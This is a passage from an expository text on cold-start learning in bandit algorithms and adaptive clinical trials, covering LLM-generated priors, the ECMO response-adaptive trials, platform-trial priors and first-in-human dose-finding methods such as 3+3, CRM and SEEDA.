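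In the colon-cancer system, the language model only reads notes, and the knowledge about treatments comes from patients' records. A language model can also supply the knowledge itself. *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* (Alamdari, Cao and Wilson, 2024) uses a language model to simulate many different people and trains a bandit on the simulated answers before the bandit interacts with real people.

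Their method first generates imaginary users, each with an age, an income, political views and so on. It then tells the model to adopt each user's point of view and choose between two options. It asks about each pair in both orders, because the order tends to influence a language model's choice. The answers become rewards for training LinUCB, which then continues to learn from real people.

One test used charity fundraising emails in four styles. After 1,000 decisions, regret was 14–17% lower with pretraining from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku or Mistral Small than with a cold start. But the 1,000 donors were also imaginary, and GPT-4o determined their preferences. The test therefore shows some agreement between language models' outputs, and it is circular in the same way as the colon-cancer simulation.

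The other test used real answers from a 2020 survey, in which 1,970 Americans each chose five times between two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in effectiveness, side effects, country of origin and other respects. Alamdari and colleagues pretrained the bandit on 10,000 simulated people, then had it predict the real choices. Over the first 1,000 decisions, its regret was 19–20% lower than that of a bandit without pretraining. With GPT-3.5 as the source of the simulated people, the reduction shrank from 19% to 15% after 2,000 decisions and 8% after all 9,855, as the bandit without pretraining caught up.

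This is good evidence that a language model can supply a useful prior about people's preferences. But the survey measured which vaccine people would accept, not which one protected them better. Preferences may be close to what the designers of an app like HeartSteps need to know. In chemotherapy, however, the reward is whether the cancer returns, and a clinic can't learn that by asking a model to imagine a patient's preferences. A model might recommend arm A because its training data included reports of N0147, but the clinic could get the same information more reliably from the trial report.

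### When simulated preferences do harm

Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, tested how wrong the simulated answers can be before they do more harm than good. They reversed a share of the answers, pretrained LinUCB on the altered set, and compared it with a cold start. The table shows the reduction in regret for GPT-4o on the vaccine survey. Negative numbers mean that the prior increased regret.

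| Share of answers reversed | With 1,000 simulated answers | With 10,000 simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −32.4% |

Generating more answers helps when most of them are right and hurts when most are wrong. In the 50% row, half of the answers were reversed at random, leaving pure noise that favours neither option, yet the bandit did worse than if it had started with no generated answers. This is probably because it treated 10,000 worthless answers as evidence, so its starting estimates gave a high certainty that none of the features mattered, and real answers had to correct this.

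The researchers also replaced up to 70% of the answers with random ones and found no clear harm. They conclude that random errors are much milder than reversed answers. But with only two options, a random replacement matches the original answer half the time, so replacing 70% of the answers changes only 35% of them. The table suggests that a prior with 35% of its answers reversed still helps. The two experiments are therefore consistent, and neither shows that random errors are safe.

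The tolerance for errors depended on the survey's subject. In a survey about which immigrants to admit, 10,000 simulated answers made almost no difference, whichever of four language models supplied them. In a survey about holiday destinations, answers from GPT-4o reduced regret by 3.8%, while those from Qwen 3 increased it by 2.5% even with no errors added. The 2.5% increase is within its margin of error, but with 3,000 answers the increase was 2.4% and the margin was smaller. The model version also mattered. Answers collected from GPT-3.5 Turbo about nine months earlier had given larger gains, so a clinic would have to retest a prior whenever it changed models.

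Bayley and colleagues explain these differences with a single measure of the prior's error,

B₀ = √((θ₀ − θ*)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ*))

where θ₀ contains the starting weights, θ* the true ones, and A₀ is the precision matrix after pretraining. With a single weight, B₀ is the size of the error times the square root of the precision. A mistake therefore costs more if the bandit is sure of it. If B₀ is smaller than it would be from a cold start, their theory gives a better guarantee on regret.

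That condition is strict. If the true weight is 0.2, a cold start with an estimate of 0 and a precision of 1 has a B₀ of 0.2. A prior with a much better estimate of 0.15 and a precision of 101 has a B₀ of 0.5, so the theory doesn't guarantee that it will help. The researchers did not calculate B₀ for the cold start in their surveys and used it only to rank the four language models. In all three surveys, the ranking matched the order of the gains exactly, although many of the gains differed by less than their margins of error.

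Calculating B₀ requires an estimate of the true weights, which the study took from the real survey answers. A clinic facing a cold start has no such answers. It could collect some in a pilot and might then use B₀ to detect a bad prior before the main group of patients arrives, but the pilot patients would have to start without that check.

### Priors for arms that nobody has tried

Language models may be more useful for new arms, because they can work from a description when there are no outcomes. In *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026), a language model reads each new online comment, and the system converts the result into a Beta prior for Thompson sampling. *LLM-PriorCB* uses a language model when both the situation and the possible actions are described in words. The model estimates the reward of each action in each situation in advance,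 and the bandit receives these estimates through a separate prior for each action.

Both designs leave the decisions to the bandit. *LLM-PriorCB* points out that a language model that decides directly doesn't reliably estimate its own uncertainty. A Beta prior makes the uncertainty explicit, and designers who distrust a model's prediction for a new therapy can give it less weight, as with Beta(2,3) in the first section. The weight should depend on how accurate such predictions have been for other new therapies, which tests on comments can't measure.

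### A field study with activity messages

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared bandits and language models in a health programme with real people. The programme sent daily messages for four weeks to encourage physical activity. Of 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part, mostly young adults from universities. Each day they answered questions about their mood and confidence, wrote a few words about their situation, received a message and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

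The messages used one of four techniques: reviewing one's own progress, the benefits of exercise, the costs of inactivity, or comparison with other people. Every day, the system picked one of five methods at random for each participant:

- a random technique with a fixed message
- a technique chosen by a bandit, with a fixed message
- a technique and message chosen by a language model
- the same, but with the person's recent messages and ratings included in the prompt
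- a technique chosen by a bandit, with a message written by a language model

Participants rated messages from the language model as substantially more helpful than fixed ones. The version that used the person's history had the highest average rating, 3.89, but the three methods that used the language model did not differ significantly. Letting a bandit choose the technique did not improve the ratings. According to Hofer and colleagues, people valued messages that responded to what they had written, which the fixed messages could not do.

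A language model can help with the cold start by writing a relevant message for a new user on the first day, before anyone has rated anything. But the model on its own relied heavily on a single technique, so it would produce little evidence about whether another worked better. The bandit tried the techniques more systematically.

The study was a weak test of what a bandit can add. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, give the bandit's formula for the expected rating as

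expected rating = X·β + γₐ

where X describes the person's state that day and γₐ is the effect of technique a. The weights β are the same for all four techniques, so X·β raises or lowers all the predictions equally and has no influence on which technique comes out best. As printed, the bandit could learn which technique was best on average, but not that a tired person needs a different message from a confident one. Choosing a technique to suit the person would require separate weights for each technique.

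The two bandits also had little data. Even if all 54 people had responded on all 28 days, each method would have received only about 300 ratings, or 75 per technique, and the bandits did not share ratings. Both may have spent much of the study in their cold start. A longer study with a more flexible formula might give a different result.

The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, so the ratings don't show how people would respond to messages from current models. The ratings also don't show whether anyone exercised more. Song and colleagues looked for changes in people's motivation to exercise, but only some participants completed the questionnaires both before and after the study, and the estimated changes were small and uncertain.

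## ECMO for newborns and platform trials: allocating patients to a therapy with no track record

In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan had a treatment for newborns with failing lungs that seemed to save lives, but no randomised trial had compared it with ordinary care. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps blood out of the body, adds oxygen in a machine and returns it, which lets the lungs rest. In an earlier series without a comparison group, 28 of 40 infants weighing more than 2 kg had survived, although doctors had considered them close to death. The team wanted a proper trial but was reluctant to withhold ECMO from half the infants. As a compromise, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, changed the odds of assigning each treatment after every outcome. Adjusting the odds during a trial in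 this way is called response-adaptive randomisation.

### The urn, draw by draw

The method, known as the randomised play-the-winner rule, works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care (a ventilator and drugs). For each infant, the statisticians drew a ball at random and put it back. They then added a ball for the same treatment if the infant survived, or for the other treatment if the infant died. They planned to stop randomising when one treatment had gained ten balls, and to give that treatment to every infant afterwards.

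| Infant | Balls before the draw (ECMO : conventional) | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | 75% | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 to 10 | 4 : 1, rising to 10 : 1 | 80%, rising to 91% | ECMO | All survived |
| 11 and 12 | No draw | – | ECMO | Both survived |

After two infants the odds were already 3 to 1, and nobody else received conventional care.

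This was only partly bad luck. The team expected about 90% of infants to survive with ECMO and 10% without it. If, for simplicity, ECMO always works and conventional care always fails, every outcome adds an ECMO ball, and infant number k gets conventional care with probability 1/(k + 1). Among ten infants, an average of two would then get conventional care, with a 36% chance that at most one would. Bartlett and colleagues later thought they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, the average rises to 3.1 and the chance of at most one falls to 13%.

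### Why statisticians disputed the result

Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the study proved ECMO improves survival. They put the probability that ECMO was the better treatment at 1.0, but this calculation assumed that 90% of such infants die with conventional care, which critics doubted. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, reports that the one infant on conventional care was the sickest in the study. Another hospital had just published results for 15 infants with the same lung condition who were treated with gentler ventilation, and all of them survived.

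The trial revealed little about conventional care. In a Bayesian calculation with uniform priors, 11 survivors out of 11 on ECMO and one death out of one on conventional care give a 99% probability that ECMO is better, but the 95% range for survival with conventional care runs from 1% to 84%. Without the one conventional patient, the probability that ECMO is better would still be 92%. The 99% figure therefore comes mostly from the ECMO infants and from the prior, which assumes that conventional care saves half of all infants on average. Anyone who believed that good ventilation saved nearly all of them had no reason to change their mind.

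Ware and a colleague, Michael Epstein, also objected that if the two treatments were equally good, this design would still pick ECMO as the winner half the time. In a reply printed with Ware's article, Donald Berry argued that this error rate averages over results that could have happened but didn't. Berry seems right that a 50% error rate is a poor summary of 11 survivors and one death. But the objection is a fair criticism of the design, because a rule that always picks a winner can't show that the treatments differ.

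### What the later trials found

Ware's team in Boston decided that the evidence did not justify routine use of ECMO and began a second trial in 1986. They assigned infants to the two treatments with equal probability until four had died in one group, then gave all later infants the other treatment. In the randomised phase, all 9 infants on ECMO and 6 of 10 on conventional care survived. The team then treated 20 more infants with ECMO, and 19 survived.

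Berry thought the Michigan results and the historical data had by then made it unethical to randomise anyone to conventional care. In the historical data, 11 of 13 infants with severe disease had died at the hospitals of Ware's team, so the team planned for 20% survival with conventional care. But Ware concedes that they found this subgroup by searching the records for infants with high mortality, which exaggerates the risk.

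The *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), a much larger trial, settled the question. It assigned 185 infants from 55 hospitals either to referral to an ECMO centre or to conventional care where they were. Recruitment stopped early because the advantage of ECMO was clear.

| Trial | Deaths with conventional care | Deaths with ECMO |
|---|---|---|
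| Michigan, 1985 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, 1989, randomised phase | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| UK, 1996 | 54 of 92 (59%) | 30 of 93 (32%) |

The Michigan team was right that ECMO saves lives, but the benefit was much smaller than their figures suggested. The gap is partly due to differences between the patients, since about a fifth of the British infants had a diaphragmatic hernia, which is often fatal even with ECMO. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (Elbourne, Field and Mugford, 2002) combined all four randomised trials and found that ECMO cut the risk of death by 56%, with no sign that severe disability was more common among survivors. That figure comes almost entirely from the British trial.

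Adapting too early therefore left doctors without the knowledge they needed, and later patients were probably harmed as a result. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, write that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back the spread of ECMO. If the 92 British infants on conventional care had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 fewer would have died. The Michigan design doesn't account for all of these deaths, because British doctors also worried about cost and long-term disability, which a better short trial would not have resolved. The rule also worked as intended for the infants in the trial, since an ordinary design would have put about five of the first ten on conventional care. *The Story of ECMO* still presents the Michigan study as the critical trial of the treatment and credits its design with easing the ethical dilemma.

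The controversy also discouraged use of the method. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020), researchers made little use of it for the next 20 years. One exception was a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, which used the same urn rule but first assigned patients at fixed odds to ensure there were enough controls.

### How long to wait before adapting

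Most trials that adapt with Thompson sampling now begin with such a burn-in. In *A burn-in(g) question*, Tang, Baas and colleagues (2025) calculated how the burn-in's length affects a trial of two treatments with success-or-failure outcomes. They used a test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time when both treatments succeed in half of patients. The table shows the highest false-positive rate across all success rates the two treatments could share.

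| Share of patients in the burn-in | Trial of 60 patients | Trial of 240 patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 100% (never adapts) | 4.7% | 5.7% |

The errors are worst when both treatments usually succeed. The algorithm then keeps assigning patients to whichever treatment had the first successes, and the other gets so few patients that one or two failures make it look worse. The Michigan urn had the same weakness.

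For exploratory trials, Tang and colleagues suggest a burn-in of about half the planned patients, a quarter on each treatment. For trials that have to convince a regulator, they recommend exact tests, which keep the false-positive rate below 5% whatever the success rates are. The burn-in then only has to be long enough to detect a real difference. In their example with 240 patients and a difference of 20 percentage points, that takes 63 patients per treatment.

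With 60 patients and a 10-point difference between treatments, the average share of patients who received the better treatment was highest with a burn-in of one patient per treatment, and it fell only slowly at first as the burn-in grew. Very short burn-ins also carried about a 20% chance that at least 55% of patients would get the worse treatment.

Researchers have often chosen the length of the burn-in without giving a reason. Tang and colleagues found no clear justification in any of the trials they listed, and *Informed Burn-In Decisions in RAR* (2025) proposes a formula for choosing it. A burn-in of any length protects later patients from decisions based on two or three outcomes. It doesn't help the first patients, who get even odds, as they would from Thompson sampling with identical priors.

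### Limits on the odds and rules for stopping

Researchers can also limit how far the odds move once adaptation begins. The ARREST trial, which Tang and colleagues reanalysed, tested ECMO in adults whose hearts had stopped and did not respond to defibrillation. The researchers planned to enrol up to 150 patients in groups of 30. Patients in the first group had even odds of being assigned to ECMO or standard care. After that, the chance of being assigned to standard care would equal the probability that standard care was better, kept between 25% and 75%. The researchers would stop the trial if the probability that either treatment was better exceeded 0.986.

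After the first 30 patients, the probability that ECMO was better was 0.9861, and the trial stopped. The allocation odds never changed, so the trial, though known as response-adaptive, worked in practice like an ordinary trial with an early stopping rule. Its weak point was the stopping threshold, which the researchers had set by simulating trials in which 12% of patients survived with either treatment. Tang and colleagues show that the false-positive rate could exceed 5% if the true survival rate were elsewhere between 2% and 22%. They suggest a stricter threshold and 30 patients per treatment before the first analysis, which would have controlled the error rate with similar power (the chance of detecting a real difference).

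Another restriction makes the odds respond less strongly to the evidence. If P is the current probability that the new treatment is better, a patient gets it with probability

P^c / (P^c + (1 − P)^c)

With c = 1 this is Thompson sampling, and with c = 0 patients are equally likely to get either treatment. If P is 0.9 and c is ½, the chance of getting the favored treatment is 75% instead of 90%. Researchers can also raise c from 0 to ½ during the trial, which works like a gradual burn-in. Robertson and colleagues simulated these options for 200 patients and two treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%.

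| Method | Average number of successes | Chance that the worse treatment gets over 20 patients more than the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 60 | 7% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 14% |
| c rising from 0 to ½ | 63 | 4% |
| Play-the-winner urn | 61 | 1% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 70 | 0% |

The version with rising c keeps more than half of the gain from Thompson sampling and has less risk of a bad imbalance than tossing a coin. The urn rule hardly adapts in this setting because neither treatment succeeds often enough to fill the urn with its own balls. It caused so much trouble in the Michigan trial because the urn started with only two balls and the difference in outcomes was extreme.

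### Adding an arm to a running trial

In a platform trial, researchers test several treatments against a shared control group, drop those that fail and add new ones as they become available. Berry coined the term for I-SPY 2, a trial of drugs given before breast cancer surgery. Each new treatment is a cold start for one arm of a trial that already has a good deal of data on the others.

Plain Thompson sampling handles new therapies badly. Like therapy B in the first section, a new arm with a uniform prior gets the next patient with probability 1 − p, where p is the known success rate of the best existing arm. However promising a new drug is, its chance of getting the next patient is 80% if 20% of patients recover on the best existing treatment, but only 10% if 90% do.

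I-SPY 2 sets the odds of being assigned each drug separately for each tumour type, using the probability that the drug works for that type. About a fifth of patients get the control treatment regardless of the results. A drug that has just joined has no outcomes in the trial, so its first odds can depend only on the model's prior. They stay close to the prior for months, because the main outcome is whether any cancer remains at surgery, which takes place months after treatment starts. Stopping rules limit how long a poor drug can stay. In the original design, a drug left the trial as a success once its predicted chance of succeeding in a further trial of 300 patients reached 85%. It left as a failure if that chance fell below 10% for every tumour type, and no drug could have more than 120 patients.

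REMAP-CAP, a trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, was already running when COVID-19 appeared, and its researchers added new arms for the disease. In their 2021 report on two arthritis drugs, tocilizumab and sarilumab, they describe a simpler rule in which patients initially had an equal chance of receiving each option available at their hospital, and the odds could change after interim analyses. By the time of the report, they had assigned 353 patients to tocilizumab, 402 to the control group and only 48 to sarilumab. Equal odds prevent the problem with 1 − p, but an arm that joins late or is available at few hospitals can still end up with very few patients.

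Adding arms can also bias results if a new drug is compared with control patients who enrolled before it arrived. Care for COVID-19 improved within months, so a later drug would look better than it was. Changing the odds of assignment can create the same distortion even between treatments tested over the same months. Suppose two treatments are identical, and survival rises from 50% among the first 100 patients to 70% among the next 100. If treatment A gets half of the first group and 80% of the second, 62% of its patients survive, compared with 56% for treatment B. Comparing only patients who enrolled in the same period removes the error but leaves fewer patients to compare.

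### Borrowing from an earlier trial of the same drug

A therapy that is new to the trial may have been tested elsewhere. The power prior uses the old results but gives each old patient less weight than a new one:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a × π₀(θ)

Here θ is the drug's success rate, L is the likelihood of the old data, π₀ is the prior before those data, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose 60 of 100 patients in an earlier trial responded to the drug. With a = 0.3, the 100 patients count as 30, of whom 18 responded. Combining these data with a uniform prior gives Beta(19,13), which has a mean of 59%.

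The designers have to choose a in advance, and in its simplest form it stays the same even if new patients respond quite differently. The robust mixture prior can adjust:

prior(θ) = w × (prior from old data) + (1 − w) × (vague prior)

The weight w is the initial probability that the old data are relevant. After new outcomes arrive, Bayes' rule changes it to

w·m₁ / (w·m₁ + (1 − w)·m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that the two parts of the prior gave to those outcomes. The table applies both methods to the earlier trial. It assumes that the existing treatment is known to succeed in 50% of patients, and that the mixture combines the full old data with a uniform prior at w = 0.5.

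| Prior for the new drug | Chance that Thompson sampling gives it to the first patient | Estimate if 12 of 20 new patients respond | Estimate if 6 of 20 respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no borrowing | 0.50 | 59% | 32% |
| Power prior, a = 0.3 | 0.86 | 60% | 48% |
| Old data at full weight | 0.98 | 60% | 55% |
| Mixture, w = 0.5 | 0.74 | 60% | 35% |

If only 6 of 20 respond, w falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and the old trial has little influence on the mixture. The power prior's estimate for the drug is still 48%. The mixture is therefore safer when nobody knows whether the old patients resembled the new ones. For the first patient, though, both methods depend on the designers' judgement.

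The Boston trial shows how much the weight given to earlier patients can matter. In one analysis, Ware based the prior for survival with conventional care on the 13 earlier infants, of whom 2 survived, and gave each of them full weight. Combining such a prior with the trial's own result for conventional care, 6 survivors out of 10, gives an estimated survival rate of 36%. The estimate would be 48% at a weight of 0.3 and 58% if the earlier infants were left out. In the British trial, 41% of infants on conventional care left hospital alive. The patients in the two trials weren't identical, but the comparison suggests that the old records were more useful than their flaws implied, and that the number of survivors in Boston was partly luck.

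### Borrowing from related treatments

If nobody has ever taken a therapy, results for a similar one may still help. Tocilizumab and sarilumab block the same receptor, for example, and two drug combinations may share an ingredient. A model can express this as a correlation ρ between the unknown effects of the two therapies. Suppose both effects have a prior mean of zero and variance v, and a trial of the first therapy finds an average effect ȳ with standard error e. The best estimate for the second therapy is then

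ρ × ȳ × v / (v + e²)

If the prior standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the observed benefit of the first therapy is 12 points with a standard error of 5, and the correlation between the two therapies' benefits is ρ = 0.5, the estimated benefit is 9.6 points for the first therapy and 4.8 points for the second, which no patient has received. The standard deviation for the second therapy falls only from 10 to 8.9, so most of the uncertainty about it remains. But the probability that it helps rises from 0.50 to 0.70, and Thompson sampling would initially favor it over the control with that probability.

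In *Bayesian Sequential Learning for Clinical Trials of Multiple Correlated Medical Interventions*, Chick, Gans and Yapar (2021) base a trial design on correlations between therapies. After each set of results, their method identifies the therapy most worth testing next, taking into account what its results would reveal about the others. It weighs the expected benefit to future patients against the cost of continuing the trial. Their examples are trials of several doses and of drug combinations.

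Researchers used a similar idea in ASTIN, a stroke trial that Berry helped design to compare 15 doses of one drug with a placebo. The model assumed that neighbouring doses have similar effects, so each patient's result also changed the estimates for nearby doses. The algorithm assigned low doses first and, when these showed no effect, moved up until it was assigning only the highest doses and placebo. The drug didn't work at any dose. The rules did not allow the trial to stop until 500 patients had 90-day results, and by then the researchers had enrolled 966.

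The danger lies in choosing ρ. In the colon-cancer trial N0147, a high correlation would have carried the verdict against cetuximab with oxaliplatin over to the combination with irinotecan, where the limited results pointed the other way. A model that assumes a strong correlation could stop a trial before anyone finds out whether such a difference is real. (Toxicity limits, which the next section covers, are a separate matter, because a related drug's benefits don't show that a new one is safe.)

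### Should trials change the odds at all?

Statisticians still disagree about how to allocate patients to a new therapy. Berry argues that treating patients well during a trial matters as much as treating them well afterwards, and that the right design depends on how many patients there will be. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 Americans a year, so it may be reasonable to randomise thousands of people in a fixed design to get a reliable answer. Tay–Sachs disease affects fewer than 50 American newborns a year, so a trial may include most of the patients who could ever benefit. For a disease this rare, Berry would give each new therapy to every available patient until the death rate shows it is no better than current care.

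The simulation of 200 patients gives a rough idea of this trade-off. Thompson sampling produced 5 more successes than assigning patients at even odds. Suppose it also made the trial's conclusion less reliable, so that doctors were one percentage point more likely to adopt the worse treatment. If the treatments' success rates differed by 10 percentage points, this would mean, on average, one fewer success per 1,000 future patients. The gain within the trial would outweigh that loss only if there were fewer than 5,000 future patients.

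Critics doubt that adaptive odds benefit trial patients enough to justify the problems they cause. Robertson and colleagues quote the statistician Peter Thall, who advises anyone offered such a design to "Just Say No". In Thall's simulations of trials with up to 200 patients, Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one. Other critics object that adaptive odds lower power and can distort results when patients or care change over time. Robertson and colleagues reply that much of this evidence concerns Thompson sampling and its close relatives in two-arm trials. Some other methods reduce treatment failures slightly while keeping the same power as even odds. Results for trials with several arms are mixed. In some simulations, adaptive odds give more power when only one treatment works, but in others they make it harder to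 identify the best treatment.

Ware also objects to changing the odds gradually. Late in an adaptive trial, the odds may be 10 to 1, and an occasional patient still gets a treatment that everyone involved expects to be worse. The Boston design avoided this by keeping the odds even and then ending randomisation. Ware's objection is strongest when the outcome is death and the difference is large. It is weaker in a platform trial with five drugs, where stopping at the first clear difference would leave the other comparisons unfinished.

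Regulators have become more open to these designs. In a 2010 draft, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called the use of simulations to demonstrate a trial's error rate "controversial and not fully understood". According to Berry, its final guidance in 2019 accepted such simulations and told companies what to submit for Bayesian and other complex adaptive trials. The International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators, published a draft guideline on adaptive trials, E20, in 2025, and the FDA published a draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials in January 2026. The 2019 guidance also addresses the weakness in ARREST's threshold. Under that guidance, if the death rate in the control group is far from what the designers assumed, they have to run new simulations at the observed rate before anyone relies on the result.

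## First-in-human dosing: limiting harm when nothing is known about a drug

Before anyone has taken a drug, the only evidence about its dangers comes from laboratory and animal studies. That evidence did not predict the effects of TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate the T cells of the immune system. In its first human trial, in London in March 2006, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that all six men given the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes and were critically ill within 16 hours, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, two of them after long periods of organ support.

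The trial's starting dose was effectively a prior, although the trial did not use a bandit. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks. The volunteers received 0.1 mg per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose. That margin would have been ample if humans and monkeys had responded in the same way and differed only moderately in sensitivity.

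Humans and monkeys did not respond in the same way. The company believed that the drug's target, the receptor CD28, was identical in the two species, but a later review found small differences in the part that the drug binds to. The review *Living in LALA land* adds that researchers had underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, the Fc region, in activating cells. Testing more monkeys would not have revealed the danger, just as collecting more confounded records does not remove confounding. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) now warns that a close match between the human and animal targets doesn't guarantee similar effects.

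### One volunteer at a time

The wrong starting dose could have injured fewer than six people if the team had waited longer between volunteers. The plan was to test four doses, from 0.1 to 5 mg per kilogram, with at least 14 days between dose levels. But all the volunteers at each level were to be dosed on the same day, and the infusions in the first group began only 10 minutes apart. The first headaches came 50 minutes after infusion. Attarwala reports that the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when the team infused the last volunteer.

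The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) recommends leaving a "proper interval" before the next person receives the drug, long enough for problems to emerge. One of its designs treats volunteers in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo. Six pairs need five intervals, so one-day intervals would add five days at each dose. Such intervals would probably have limited the harm from TGN1412 to one person. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports similar advice from a British government inquiry, which said that only one person should receive the first dose in trials of this type.

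In bandit terms, the interval ensures that each outcome arrives before the next choice, but only if the harm appears quickly. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug whose toxicity appeared too late to be detected within any practical interval between patients. Animals had tolerated a hundred times the human dose, and in a pilot study 43 patients took the drug for two or four weeks without obvious liver damage. In the next trial, a patient developed liver toxicity in week 13. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients became severely ill and five of them died.

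### Treating doses as arms

Dose-finding can be treated as a bandit problem in which each dose is an arm. Each patient produces two outcomes, whether the drug helped and whether it caused a serious side effect, called a dose-limiting toxicity. Cancer trials have traditionally looked only at toxicity. They assume that higher doses work better, so they search for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose whose risk of toxicity stays within a set limit.

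The usual method is the 3+3 rule:

1. Give the lowest dose to three patients.
2. If none has a toxicity, move up one dose. If two or three do, stop.
3. If exactly one does, treat three more patients at the same dose. Move up if none of them has a toxicity, and otherwise stop.
4. Recommend the dose below the one where the trial stopped.

If a dose harms a share p of patients, the chance that the trial moves past it is

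(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The 3+3 rule has a 71% chance of escalating past a dose that harms 20% of patients and a 23% chance of escalating past one that harms 45%. It therefore often stops too early and sometimes goes too far. It also bases each decision on at most six patients and uses no results from patients treated at other doses.

The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses all the patients. The designers first guess the risk of toxicity at every dose, from animal data or from trials of a similar drug, borrowed as in the previous section. The method then assumes that the true risk at dose k is

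pₖ = sₖᵃ

where sₖ is the guess and a is a single unknown number. If a = 1, the guesses are right. If a is below 1, every dose is more toxic than the designers thought, and if it is above 1, every dose is safer. One patient's outcome changes the estimate of a, and so changes the estimated risk at all the doses, including those nobody has tried.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, use guesses of 2%, 6%, 12%, 20%, 30% and 40% for six doses. Suppose the prior for a is the exponential distribution with mean 1, three patients take dose 3, and one has a toxicity. The posterior is proportional to

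e⁻ᵃ × 0.12ᵃ × (1 − 0.12ᵃ)²

and its mean is 0.65. The estimated risk at dose 3 rises from 12% to 0.12^0.65, or 25%. The table shows the effect on the other doses, and what would have happened with no toxicities or two.

| Dose | Guess | After 0 of 3 toxicities | After 1 of 3 | After 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% | 8% | 28% |
| 2 | 6% | 1% | 16% | 40% |
| 3 (the dose given) | 12% | 3% | 25% | 50% |
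| 4 | 20% | 7% | 35% | 59% |
| 5 | 30% | 14% | 46% | 67% |
| 6 | 40% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| Highest dose at or below 30% | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

With separate priors for each dose, these three patients would have changed only the third row. Sharing information across doses protects later patients if the results are bad, because the method moves away from doses 4 to 6 before anyone takes them. But it can also raise the dose too quickly after good results. After three patients without a toxicity, the method would jump from dose 3 to dose 6, so trial teams usually forbid skipping doses.

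The model's fixed shape can also make it underestimate the risk of a higher dose. Suppose dose 3 harms 12% of patients but dose 4 harms 60%. If three patients take dose 3, there is a 68% chance that none has toxicity, and the method would then estimate the risk at dose 4 as 7%. Only results from patients who take dose 4 can correct that estimate.

*On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2021) recommends Thompson sampling for dose-finding, partly because its prior can include the assumption that toxicity rises with dose. But like the CRM and the 3+3 rule, it can adjust the dose only by using results from people who have already taken the drug. The trial's designers still have to choose the lowest dose themselves, and in the TGN1412 trial the dose they chose was too high.

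### A limit on average toxicity

Shen and colleagues designed an algorithm called SEEDA that tries to help as many trial patients as possible while limiting toxicity. Its constraint is

P(share of the n patients who have a toxicity ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the limit, 35% in their main simulation, and δ is a small probability of failure. The limit applies to the average over the whole trial, and only with high probability. It places no limit on the risk to any one patient.

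SEEDA starts by trying every dose once, whatever the results. With the four doses planned for TGN1412, it would reach 50 times the dose that made six men critically ill, unless someone stopped the trial. After trying every dose, SEEDA estimates a, adds a margin for uncertainty, and rules out every dose whose risk still exceeds θ. It then applies a UCB rule for benefit to the remaining doses.

The rule excludes only doses that are almost certainly too toxic, although Shen and colleagues describe the remaining doses as meeting the limit with high confidence. Toxicity falls as the parameter a rises, so adding a margin to a makes every dose look safer. After one toxicity in three in the example above, a margin of 0.6 would lower the estimate for dose 6 from 55% to 32%, and the dose would stay available. A cautious rule would subtract the margin and allow only doses that are almost certainly safe.

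In the main simulation, the six doses caused toxicity in 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60% of patients. Benefit rose to 60% at dose 3 and stayed there, so the two most toxic doses gave no extra benefit. Each trial had 300 groups of three patients. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the share of patients at each dose.

| Method | Patients given a dose above the limit | Average risk of toxicity | Average chance of benefit |
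|---|---|---|---|
| SEEDA | 17% | 20% | 52% |
| SEEDA-Plateau | 16% | 20% | 54% |
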